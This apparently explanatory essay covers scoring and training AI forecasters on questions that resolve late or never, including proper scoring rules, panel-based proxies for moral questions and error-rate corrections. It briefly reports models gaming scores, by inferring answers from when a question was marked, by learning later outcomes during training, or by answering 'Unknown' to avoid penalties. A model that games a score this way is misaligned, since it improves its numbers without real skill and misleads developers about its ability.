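# Training signals for forecasts that resolve late or never

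## Why some forecasts cannot be scored when they are made

A forecast here is a probability for a question whose answer nobody knows yet, such as a 30% chance that a bill passes by June. Meteorologists have long checked their probabilities against the weather, which helps them see where they go wrong. Developers now do something similar with language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. They score a model's probabilities against what happened and use the score to adjust the model.

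Scoring a forecast requires an answer to compare it with. Many of the questions people most want forecast have no answer for decades, and some never get one. Nobody can look up today how a pension reform will have worked out in fifty years, or whether a moral view that seems obvious now would survive a thorough argument. Researchers in economics, statistics and AI have proposed substitutes for the missing answers. Some substitutes work better than others, and a model trained on one learns to predict the substitute.

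### From question to training signal

In early 2026 Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran a tournament for AI systems. One question was whether OpenAI would file the first registration papers for a stock-market listing before March 15. The site's own bots received the question, the criteria for a yes, and a summary of the news. They had to write down how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, one scenario leading to a no and one leading to a yes, and finally a probability.

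Suppose a model writes 20%. After the deadline, someone checks whether the papers exist and declares the answer, which forecasters call resolution. A formula then turns the probability and the answer into a score. Metaculus uses its scores to rank the bots, but a developer can also use scores to train a model. Typically, the model answers the same question several times, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to make answers like the better-scoring ones more likely and answers like the worse-scoring ones less likely. These small changes add up over thousands of questions. The training signal is the number that this process pushes the model to improve.

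The scoring formula affects which probability a forecaster has reason to state. Suppose she states a probability q, and the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The obvious penalty, the distance between q and y, encourages her to exaggerate. If she believes the chance is 70% and says 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she says 100%, it is only 0.3.

The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, squares the distance: (q − y)², where lower is better. The model that said 20% gets 0.04 if OpenAI doesn't file and 0.64 if it does. Squaring removes the reward for exaggeration, and the proof takes two lines. Let p be the forecaster's real belief. Her expected score is

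p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report does not affect the last term. The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report is better than any other. A scoring rule with this property is strictly proper.

The log score is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and higher is better. If she believes an event has probability p and reports q, her expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest only at q = p. The log and Brier scores differ in how they treat confident mistakes. Suppose an event happens that one forecaster had put at 1% and another at 0.1%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and the log score has no lower limit. A developer who cares about rare disasters may want this heavier penalty,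 but it also means that one surprise can outweigh the signal from many ordinary questions.

The proof depends on the forecaster's attitude to risk. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 schemes for rewarding reports that nobody can verify, points out that honesty is the best policy only for a forecaster who cares solely about the expected score. A contestant who wins money only for first place, for example, has a reason to gamble. Training on average scores largely avoids this problem.

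The proof holds however the value of y is determined. If a clerk set y by tossing a fair coin, a strictly proper rule would give the best expected score to a forecast of 50% on every question, whatever its subject.

On ordinary questions, which resolve within weeks or months, the outcome y can be observed, and the best AI systems were about level with the best people by the second half of 2026. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) gives the newest figures. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935) and was down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four individual places. In a separate Metaculus contest that ended in September, an AI came first for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human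 forecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) draws the same conclusion about superforecasters, the people with the best records in past tournaments. However, its human forecasts date from 2024, and *Not So Fast*, by the human superforecasting company Good Judgment, objects to the comparison for that reason. None of these contests tests forecasts made decades ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) lists such long-range forecasts, along with conditional ones, among the things that AI systems have yet to show they can do well.

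### Four ways for an answer to be missing

**The outcome comes late.** Some philanthropists have started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked an AI forecaster how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It gave 7%, after a run that took five minutes and cost eight dollars. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question. Their agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, since all three may rely on the same evidence and make the same mistake with it. The forecasts can't be scored for fourteen years, and by then nobody will be using these models. Scoring may be impossible even then, because the United States doesn't routinely count colds, which the AI listed among its reasons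 for doubt.

**Some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them or pay the forecaster.** Lehmann's small-scale example is a manager who asks an employee for the chance that the firm goes bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy once the quarter is over. If the firm goes bankrupt, the employee is not paid. The large-scale version is a question about human extinction. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of disaster is p and reports q. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty normally has a term for each outcome, but the disaster term drops out because that penalty never reaches the forecaster. The remaining term, (1 − p)q², is smallest at q = 0 whatever p is, so a forecaster who thinks the risk is one in ten and a forecaster who thinks it is one in a million should both report zero. The log score has the same problem. So does training an AI model, even though the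 model has no use for money, because a developer who scores extinction forecasts by waiting will only ever record survivals.

**The forecast depends on a condition that is not met.** Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking how likely a stock-market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. If the Democrats lose, the question has no outcome. Prediction markets refund the bets in this case, and a training run would have to discard the question. This is a problem because a decision-maker usually wants a forecast for every option but takes only one. Lehmann notes that policy-makers are unlikely ever to see the consequences of the decision they didn't take.

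**The answer is an ideal that no event can settle.** One example is whether the welfare of people who will live a thousand years from now matters as much as the welfare of people alive today. Polls, votes and occasional court rulings on such questions show what certain people thought at the time, but no later event will show whether those people were right.

Waiting would settle the question about colds, given decent statistics, but it would not settle the ones about extinction, the election that went the other way, or the moral claim. A single question can also combine several difficulties. "If governments adopt this treaty, will humanity survive to 2200?" depends on a condition and has a distant date, and if the answer is no, nobody will be alive to be paid.

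### Idealized agreement

People who ask whether a moral claim is right usually want to know more than how many people agree with it, but they may not want to commit to a view of what moral truth is. They can instead ask about idealized agreement, which is what suitably informed people would agree on once further reflection and argument would no longer change their minds. The forecasting question is the same whether one thinks this agreement is the moral truth or the best evidence we could hope for of a truth that doesn't depend on anyone's agreement.

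The idea goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his essay *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). Peirce held that our conception of a thing is our conception of its practical effects. He thought the only effect of real things is to cause beliefs, so to explain reality he had to distinguish true beliefs from false ones. He defined the truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". For example, investigators might measure the speed of light using the transits of Venus, the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, or laboratory apparatus. Their figures differ at first but converge as each improves his method, whatever the investigators had hoped to find.

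Opinion in the year 2100 differs from idealized agreement because it depends on birth rates, schooling, censorship and fashion as well as on arguments. Peirce allowed that human perversity might lead everybody to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the species lasts. He thought that this would not change the true opinion, and that if another species with a taste for investigation arose after us, it would have to reach that opinion in the end. So a forecaster can consistently give 80% to idealized agreement in favour of some claim and 30% to most people holding it in 2100. If she must give a single number and an opinion poll in 2100 will determine her Brier score, her expected penalty is 0.46 for reporting 80% and 0.21 for reporting 30%. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means it rewards her for reporting her true probability of the outcome being scored, and here that outcome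 is the poll result.

Applying Peirce's idea to ethics requires the further assumption that well-informed people with different starting points would eventually agree. Ethics has no obvious equivalent of the observations of Jupiter's moons that help people measure the speed of light, and people might stop changing their minds while they still disagreed. The expectation of convergence is contentious even for truth in general, and Legg defends Peirce against an objection to it in *Charles Peirce’s Limit Concept of Truth*. A forecaster needn't settle this in advance. She can give a 60% probability that they would agree on the claim, 10% that they would agree on its denial and 30% that they would never agree. But whoever writes the question has to decide how to count the case where they never agree.

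A second worry comes from the same essay. Peirce imagines a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything has touched it, and asks whether it was hard. He replies that what would have happened in circumstances that never arose is not a question of fact, only of how best to arrange the facts we have. If so, there is also no fact about what a deliberation would conclude if nobody holds it, and a probability for that conclusion can't be right or wrong. Peirce is not consistent about this, since a few pages later he relies on the opinion that investigation would finally reach. Later in life he gave more weight to what would happen in hypothetical circumstances. Atkins (2018), in *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion*, reports him as claiming that truth is what we would believe if we could work out the right method of inquiry. Anyone who forecasts idealized agreement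 has to side with the later Peirce and accept that there is a fact about where inquiry would lead even if nobody carries it out.

### A panel of philosophers

Suppose a model is given the claim about people a thousand years from now and must state the probability that a panel of philosophers, with a year and every relevant argument, would endorse it. The panel endorses a claim if most of its members vote for it at the end of the year. The model answers 70%.

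The panel is a compromise between an event and an ideal because its verdict could in principle be observed. Somebody could hire the philosophers, wait a year and count the votes, and the model would then get a Brier score of 0.09 or 0.49. But a training run needs thousands of questions, and paying a year of salaries for each one would be too expensive. In nearly every case, nobody will convene the panel, and the forecast will depend on a condition that isn't met.

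Any verdict the panel reaches comes from particular people who stopped arguing after twelve months, and they may share errors that a longer argument would have removed. Suppose one model has learned which moral theories are popular in philosophy departments, and another is better at working out which arguments would survive a century of criticism. The first may well predict the panel's verdicts better, and if it does, training on those verdicts will favour it.

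## Choosing what will count as the answer

To score forecasts of idealized agreement, a developer needs a procedure that returns a yes or a no. The panel of philosophers does that, but "a year and every relevant argument" leaves much of the procedure unspecified. The question writer has to decide who sits on the panel, what they read, how they vote, and what happens if they stay divided. Each decision can change the probability a forecaster should state, even if her view of the claim itself stays the same.

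### From an ideal to a verdict

The panel judging the earlier claim that the welfare of people a thousand years from now matters as much as ours could be made up of specialists in the ethics of future generations. They know the arguments best, but some of them may have chosen the subject because they already accepted the claim. Philosophers from other fields would have less of this bias but would spend much of the year catching up. If the question writer gives the panel a reading list, she decides which arguments they will hear, but without one they may never come across the best argument.

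If she settles on eleven philosophers and a secret ballot, she still needs a voting rule. Suppose each member votes independently and has a 70% chance of choosing the ideal answer, meaning the one idealized agreement would give. If six votes are enough, the panel endorses 92% of the claims whose ideal answer is yes and 8% of those whose ideal answer is no. If she requires eight votes, the figures drop to 57% and 0.4%. A yes under the eight-vote rule is therefore strong evidence that the ideal answer is yes, but a no is much weaker evidence, because the panel also rejects 43% of the claims whose ideal answer is yes.

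She also has to say what happens if the panel cannot agree. Suppose a forecaster splits her probability as before, with 60% on agreement for the claim, 10% on agreement against it and 30% on no agreement. If disagreement counts as a no, the forecaster should report 60%. If it cancels the question, only the cases where the panel agrees are scored, and the forecaster should report 60/70, or about 86%. If a majority vote decides, and the forecaster thinks a divided panel is equally likely to vote for or against the claim, she should report 75%.

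Even questions about plain events need rules like these. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes how Polymarket, a large prediction market, settles its questions. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands unless somebody challenges it in time. If it is challenged, holders of a digital token called UMA vote, and those who have staked more tokens get more votes. In 2025, traders exchanged over $200 million in a market on whether the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called that a suit, while others objected that he had no tie or that the pieces didn't match. The token holders voted no, and many traders protested. The traders could all see what he had worn and disagreed only about whether to call it a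 suit, a word that leaves less room for argument than "matters as much as".

### What the forecaster should report

Once the rules are fixed, the forecaster has to think about the panel as well as the claim. Let p be her probability that the ideal answer is yes. Let a be the chance that the panel's verdict is yes when the ideal answer is yes, and b the chance that its verdict is yes when the ideal answer is no. A yes can come about in two ways. Either the ideal answer is yes and the panel gets it right, which has probability ap, or the ideal answer is no and the panel gets it wrong, which has probability b(1 − p). Her probability of a yes verdict is therefore

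q = ap + b(1 − p).

Since the verdict determines her score, q is also her best report under any strictly proper rule.

Suppose she is 90% confident in the claim, and the panel has a = 0.8 and b = 0.3. Then q = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.75. If she reports 90% instead of 75%, her expected Brier score is worse by (0.90 − 0.75)² = 0.0225. Her best report always stays between 30% and 80%, however confident she is, because the panel makes mistakes in both directions.

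A developer who knows a and b can undo this. Solving the formula for p gives

p = (q − b)/(a − b),

and (0.75 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3) is 0.9 again. The panel was often wrong, yet the developer has lost nothing except precision, since any small mistake in q doubles when he divides it by 0.5.

### Correcting the score

The developer can also put the correction into the score itself, so that the forecaster does best by reporting p. Liu, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, show how to do this for any strictly proper rule. Take the Brier score. Let Y be the penalty that her report would earn if the true answer were yes, and N the penalty if it were no. The corrected penalty is

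[(1 − b)Y − (1 − a)N]/(a − b) after a yes verdict, and

[aN − bY]/(a − b) after a no verdict.

For a report of 90%, Y is 0.01 and N is 0.81. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the penalty is −0.31 (a bonus) after a yes verdict and 1.29 after a no verdict. On average, the forecaster gets the penalty she would have received under the ideal answer. If the ideal answer is yes, the panel returns yes 80% of the time, and her average penalty is 0.8 × (−0.31) + 0.2 × 1.29 = 0.01. If the ideal answer is no, the panel returns yes 30% of the time, and her average penalty is 0.3 × (−0.31) + 0.7 × 1.29 = 0.81.

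The correction makes the score noisier. It multiplies the variance by 1/(a − b)², which is 4 for this panel and would be 100 for a panel with a = 0.55 and b = 0.45. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, reports in its research summary *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one, even when the true answers are known. With this panel's verdicts in place of the true answers, it would take several thousand. If a equals b, the verdict is unrelated to the ideal answer, and no number of questions would help.

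All this assumes that the developer knows a and b, which seems to require the ideal answers he doesn't have. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, found a way to estimate the rates from how often judges agree. Suppose three judges vote on many claims, the ideal answer is yes for 60% of them, and each judge separately has the error rates a = 0.8 and b = 0.3. Any one judge will vote yes on 60% of the claims, any two will both vote yes on 42%, and all three on 31.8%. The developer sees only these three percentages, but he can work backwards from them:

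a + b = (0.318 − 0.60 × 0.42)/(0.42 − 0.60²) = 1.1

ab = (0.60 × 0.318 − 0.42²)/(0.42 − 0.60²) = 0.24

Only 0.8 and 0.3 have that sum and product. The percentages don't show which of the two is a, because judges who always vote against their own opinion would produce the same pattern if most ideal answers were no. So the developer also has to know whether most ideal answers are yes or no.

The method worked well on some quizzes for which Liu and Chen had the true answers. On a quiz about American state capitals, participants were wrong 45% of the time when one answer was right and 22% when the other was, and the estimates matched both figures. The method did worse when participants had to identify skin lesions. It estimated error rates of 13% and 29%, but the true rates were 29% and 43%, so participants looked more accurate than they were. In later tests on 14 sets of human forecasts, Liu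 and colleagues found that their scores reflected true accuracy better than rival schemes did. All these tests needed questions with known answers, so none could include a question about an ideal.

The estimates depend on some strong assumptions. The questions must be similar and independent of each other, so that a judge has the same error rates on all of them. The judges must also make their mistakes independently. If they instead share the same opinions and always vote together, all three percentages are 60%, the sum is 1 and the product is 0. The method then gives a = 1 and b = 0, which would mean that the judges never make mistakes, even if they all share the same prejudices.

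The forecaster, too, must know nothing about the verdict beyond what she knows about the true answer. If she has noticed that the panel dislikes a certain kind of claim, she can use that knowledge to raise her corrected score. *Replication Markets* (2020) reports a practical attempt to use the method on forecasts about scientific claims, including some that nobody was going to test. According to the paper, the remaining difficulty is finding a stand-in for the truth whose error rates are known. Without the truth to check against, the researchers could say little about whether they had picked out the real experts.

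### A prejudice that the judges share

Suppose the same panel considers the claim that the way we farm fish is a grave wrong. All eleven members grew up eating fish and would rather not stop. The panel has only a 40% chance of endorsing the claim if idealized agreement would support it, and a 30% chance, as before, if it would not. So a is 0.4 on this claim, although it averages 0.8 over the whole set.

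A forecaster who is 90% confident in the claim should now report 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39. The developer, who knows only the average rates, applies his correction and gets (0.39 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.18, so he records her as 18% confident instead of 90%. Building the correction into the score doesn't help, because with the average rates she would get her best expected score on this claim by reporting 18%.

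The correction sometimes produces an impossible probability. If the panel were biased in favour of a claim, with a = 0.95 and b = 0.6, she would report 0.915, and the developer would calculate a probability of 1.23. He would then know that something was wrong, but he would get no such warning from 0.18, because it could be a real forecast.

More verdicts of the same kind won't reveal the mistake either, because a 39% chance of a yes could mean that the claim is probably right and the panel is prejudiced, or that the claim is probably wrong and the panel is behaving normally. Statisticians face the same problem when they train programs on carelessly labelled data. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) calls it standard to assume that the chance of a wrong label depends on the true label and not on the content of the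 item, and cites evidence that this often works well enough even when it isn't quite true. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) drops the assumption and gives every item its own error rates, but working out those rates requires other assumptions, such as a limit on how high they can go. For photographs, a researcher can test such assumptions by having someone careful recheck a sample, but this isn't possible for the claim about fish because nobody can look up the ideal answer.

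A developer can correct errors that are equally likely on every claim, but he can correct errors that depend on a claim's subject only if someone knows where they lie. If he suspected the panel's judgments about fish, he could recruit some vegetarians or estimate separate error rates for claims about animals. If he somehow learned that a was 0.4, the formula would give him back 0.9. Even then he would be dividing by 0.1, so a model output of 37% instead of 39% would become 70% instead of 90%. The developer also probably shares the panel's most important prejudices, so he would have no reason to suspect them.

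### Does the procedure define the answer?

One might reply that for some questions there is no gap to correct. A fair lottery draw can't pick the wrong winner, because nobody is the rightful winner until the draw is made. If moral questions were like this, a well-chosen panel would have a = 1 and b = 0 by definition, so q would equal p, and a forecaster who predicted the panel's answer would be predicting the truth.

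In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to a question such as whether we may use pigs in medical experiments. He thinks we might still care that the extension follows a particular method of reflection, because the method is ours. If he is right, and a panel follows our method, it is hard to see what else could make its verdict wrong.

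The reply has to assume that there is no fact beyond the panel's verdict that the panel could get wrong. Carlsmith leaves that open, pointing out that we can observe where philosophers reach a consensus, but that whether the consensus is right is a different question. The reply also has to assume that we can have a reason to prefer one procedure to another without appealing to which gets the answer right. Suppose eleven specialists endorse the claim about future people and eleven generalists reject it. A defender can say that each panel is right about the question it defines, but then "does their welfare matter as much?" has become two questions with different answers. Or she can say that one panel was better chosen, which fits her view if she means that it represented people more fairly, but not if she means that its members were more likely to see the truth. Carlsmith suspects that different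 people would refine their values in different ways, and that no point of consensus is privileged.

The panel's process can also go wrong. If someone rigs a lottery, the winner isn't the rightful winner. Similarly, if the panel voted after misreading a crucial argument, most defenders of the view would want to throw the verdict out. The right answer would then be the one the panel would have given without that mistake. So the verdict the forecaster will be scored on can again differ from the answer she cares about, with a below 1 and b above 0.

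I think the reply works for conventions. If the traders in the suit market had all accepted that "suit" meant whatever the token holders voted for, they would have had nothing to protest. The reply doesn't work for idealized agreement, even if idealized agreement is all there is to moral truth, because eleven people who stop after a year may not have reached it.

### AI agents as judges

A developer can't hire the panel thousands of times, but could have AI systems give the verdicts instead. AI systems are already good at this on ordinary questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch had AI agents write 1,499 questions about news, business and politics and then, in January 2026, find the answers on the web. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched each question. On the 131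 questions where they disagreed, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie. It also cancelled five questions that had no proper answer.

A human expert then checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have cancelled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert needed 13 minutes per question on average, so using agents saves considerable time, and newer models may well do better. Errors at this rate matter little for training on questions that resolve within months.

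Some of the errors depended on the subject of the question. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list by the end of the year. The Gemini agents found no news of it and wrongly concluded that it hadn't happened, when they should have searched the list. They are likely to make the same mistake about other events that the press doesn't cover. This kind of error is uncorrectable, except that here somebody could find the mistake by checking the sanctions list and learn which questions to distrust.

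A question about an ideal has no such list. The 4.9% is a rate of disagreement with an expert who could look up what had happened, so it doesn't provide an estimate of a or b for a panel of AI judges asked about future people. There is some evidence that AI systems can be good at finding facts without being good at weighing arguments. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested AI systems on a Polish legal qualifying exam, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extracted formal details such as dates and parties with over 97% accuracy, while the models' accuracy in legal reasoning averaged below 40%. An AI grader gave too much credit for length and polished style, and sometimes rated fatally flawed answers as nearly good enough to pass. Newer models may reason much better, but showing that would still require the right answers, which human examiners supply for an exam.

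Adding more AI judges helps less than expected because they often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared several AI judges that graded texts against written criteria. When one of them was confidently wrong, the median grade from three others matched its wrong answer in 73 of 84 cases. Both the 92% figure for the eleven philosophers and the method of estimating error rates from agreement depend on judges making mistakes independently.

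A developer could instead compare the AI judges with human ones. Wen and colleagues did this for 259 disputed Polymarket questions, and the best model matched the token holders' vote on 89.58% of them. To score 100%, a model would have to match every vote, including the mistaken ones. Likewise, an AI judge that perfectly imitated the eleven philosophers would reject the claim about fish whenever they did, and the comparison would count that as a success.

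## Training on near outcomes and on one's own later forecasts

The simplest response to missing answers is to train a model only on questions that resolve soon. The developer scores it on thousands of questions about the next few weeks or months, then asks it about 2080 or ethics and hopes that the skill carries over. No panel takes part in the training, so the model isn't rewarded for matching a panel's prejudices. But it isn't rewarded for good answers about 2080 or ethics either, so those answers will depend on what it happened to learn from the questions that resolved.

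### Learning to forecast from old news

Even a question that resolves in a month takes a month to score, which is too slow for training. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) avoid the delay by asking a language model about events that have already happened but are too recent to be in its training data. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model released in April 2025, on events up to that month and tested it on events from May to August.

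Chandak and colleagues made their questions from 248,321 articles in five news outlets, including Forbes and the Hindustan Times. One language model wrote three questions about each article, each with some background, rules for resolving it and a short answer taken from the text. A typical question asks who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025, and its answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. A second model rejected 60% of the questions, mostly because the article didn't clearly settle them, and picked the best of those left for each article. More than 40% of the questions it picked contained the answer in their wording. The second model rewrote or rejected most of these, and a simple text search caught the rest. Chandak and colleagues also dropped questions with numerical answers and questions that resolved before 2024. They kept 52,183 of the 744,963 questions, at a total cost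 of about $2,200.

A model became worse at forecasting after training on 30,000 uncleaned questions, probably because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, presents this as one of the main findings. Training on 10,000 fully cleaned questions gave better results than training on 30,000 from which the researchers had removed only the giveaways.

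Before the model answers, a search program gives it up to five passages from an archive of about a million news articles, none of them published later than a month before the resolution date. The model then writes down its answer and the probability q that the answer is right. Chandak and colleagues score this with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and

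−q² if it is wrong.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states probability q, the expected score is 2pq − q². This is highest at q = p, where it equals p², so the model does best by stating its real confidence. But the score barely rewards attempting a hard question. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated at 10%, scores 0.01 on average, while writing "Unknown" with a probability of zero scores 0. A model trained on this score alone wrote "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

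Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding a full point for every right answer. The 10% guess now earns 0.11 on average. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the model still does best by reporting its honest probability, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. When they rewarded right answers without the Brier term, the model stated such poor probabilities that it scored below the zero it would have got by always reporting a probability of zero.

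On 302 test questions from outlets that the training set hadn't used, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about fifteen times its size. It also answered more questions correctly than a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, but fewer than several other large models. In a smaller experiment, training on 20,000 questions raised the model's accuracy on a validation set from 19.3% to 22.4% and its score from −0.009 to 0.086. It would have scored only 0.05 if it had given every answer a confidence of 22.4%, so its stated confidence did distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

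The model's stated confidence also became more reliable on tests of science and general knowledge. But training on open-ended questions alone did not improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so Chandak and colleagues had to add 2,000 such questions to the training set. The skill did not carry over from one format to the other even though both were about current affairs, which is a reason to doubt that it will carry over to ethics.

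### Good scores without good forecasting

A model can also do well on questions about the past without learning to forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022 and would have turned 100 in 2026. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that the answer must be no, because otherwise the question could not have been marked yet. In one published test set, at least 10% of the questions could be answered in the same way.

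Search engines can also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018. The city's virology institute appeared prominently, though few people outside China had heard of it before the pandemic. A page can have the right date and still rank highly because of something that happened later. The archive that Chandak and colleagues used has reliable dates, but the program that picks passages from it is a 2025 model, so its choices for questions from early 2024 may also reflect later events.

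A harder problem is that all the questions come from the one history that happened. For example, many questions about American politics in 2025 depend on who won the 2024 presidential election. Someone forecasting from 2023 should have averaged over both possible winners, but would have scored better on nearly every question by assuming the right one. During training, the model can learn who won from the first few hundred questions and use this on the rest, which improves its score without making it better at forecasting.

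The developer could order the questions by date, so that the model never learns about an event before it has to predict it. Paleka and colleagues point out that the model has then always been trained on what happened until shortly before each event, so it learns to predict only a short way ahead. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order. But their model had access to news up to a month before each resolution date, so their test would not have revealed a weakness at longer range.

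### From months to decades

There is very little evidence on whether people who forecast well over months also forecast well over decades. Luke Muehlhauser looked for some in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2019, and concluded that he could learn little from past forecasting exercises. Many of the old forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Few forecasters had stated probabilities, and there was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with. The Good Judgment Project, the best-known study of skilled forecasters, had mostly asked about the next one to six months.

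In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders. By 2022 all these forecasts could be scored. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the specialists did better than the others on nuclear weapons (average Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.057) but not on borders (0.097 and 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance). Accuracy fell over longer time horizons on both subjects, but 2.5 times as fast on borders.

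This gives some support to the hope of transfer, because knowledge that helped over five or ten years still helped over 25. But the study was small, with only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance.

Long-range forecasts also require distinguishing small risks from zero, which short-range forecasts barely test. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, which adds up to 63.4% over a century if the years are independent. Over 25 years it comes to 22%, but over a single month it is less than 0.1%. Always answering zero instead of the true probability would worsen a model's expected Brier score by less than a millionth on a one-month question, but by 0.05 on a 25-year question. Training on monthly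 questions therefore gives a model almost no signal for distinguishing a risk of 1% a year from no risk at all, and this difference may be most of what someone wants to know from a long-range forecast.

### From forecasting to philosophy

Transfer from forecasts of next month's news to moral claims is a different kind of problem, because no amount of waiting will settle a moral claim. The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden nevertheless thinks that transfer is one of the few promising ways to get good philosophy from AI systems. Otherwise, he expects developers to train the systems to reason as people do, or to produce arguments that people find convincing. Developers could also train a system to predict what people would think after more reflection. Finnveden sees some advantages in this, but thinks that at best it speeds up thinking that people would have done anyway.

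Finnveden's alternative is to find out which habits of thought work well on questions with feedback and use them on questions without it. For example, a system could practise spotting misleading arguments on questions where somebody knows the truth, then apply the same habit to arguments about ethics. He notes that human philosophy may have started in a similar way. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could get things done in the real world, and the intelligence this required also turned out to be useful for philosophy. People who expect smarter humans to be better philosophers rely on a similar argument, since we usually measure intelligence on tasks where we can recognise good performance.

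The analogy shows that some transfer is possible, since people are clearly better at philosophy than chimpanzees. We can't tell how much, because we would need the right answers to know how good people are. The same process may also have left us with moral intuitions that were useful to our ancestors but are wrong.

Carl Shulman, who also works on the future of AI, has turned the idea into a plan. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes it in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought. Developers would build several very capable AI systems, each with its own rules for forming beliefs. One system's rules might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another's to general principles. The systems might also differ in how much they favour simple theories, or in how they draw conclusions from evidence on questions that no observation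 can settle. The developers would test all of them on mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the ones that did best about philosophy.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks this may be the most promising plan available but sees two ways it could fail. The best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about uncheckable ones. And good reasoning may not be enough in ethics if it starts from the wrong intuitions. Suppose two of Shulman's systems are identical except that one starts out caring less about people who live far in the future. Both will make the same forecasts about elections and prove the same theorems, so they will score equally on the tests even though they disagree about whether the welfare of people a thousand years from now matters as much as ours.

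Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about how AI systems might learn philosophy, accepts that transfer could help. But he thinks philosophical reasoning may partly be a different kind of thinking from reasoning about facts. Nobody has shown whether it is, but if so, no test on factual questions would identify the systems that are good at it.

Even if he is, transfer should help with mistakes that people make everywhere. People often ignore the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a forecaster who does this will lose points on questions about epidemics. A system that stops making this mistake about epidemics may well stop making it about future generations. Prejudices like the fish-eating panel's are different, because they need not cause mistakes about next month's news. Training on near outcomes won't give a model such a prejudice, but it also won't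 remove one the model learned from human writing.

### Predicting one's own next forecast

When outcomes come late, a developer can try to score forecasts earlier instead of relying on transfer. In *Creating short-term proxies for long-term forecasts*, a talk at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Tereick argues that an early stand-in for the outcome would help to evaluate long-range forecasters, give them feedback and encourage them to gather information. One possible stand-in is the forecaster's own later forecast. Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, explains how to train or motivate a model with its own later forecasts.

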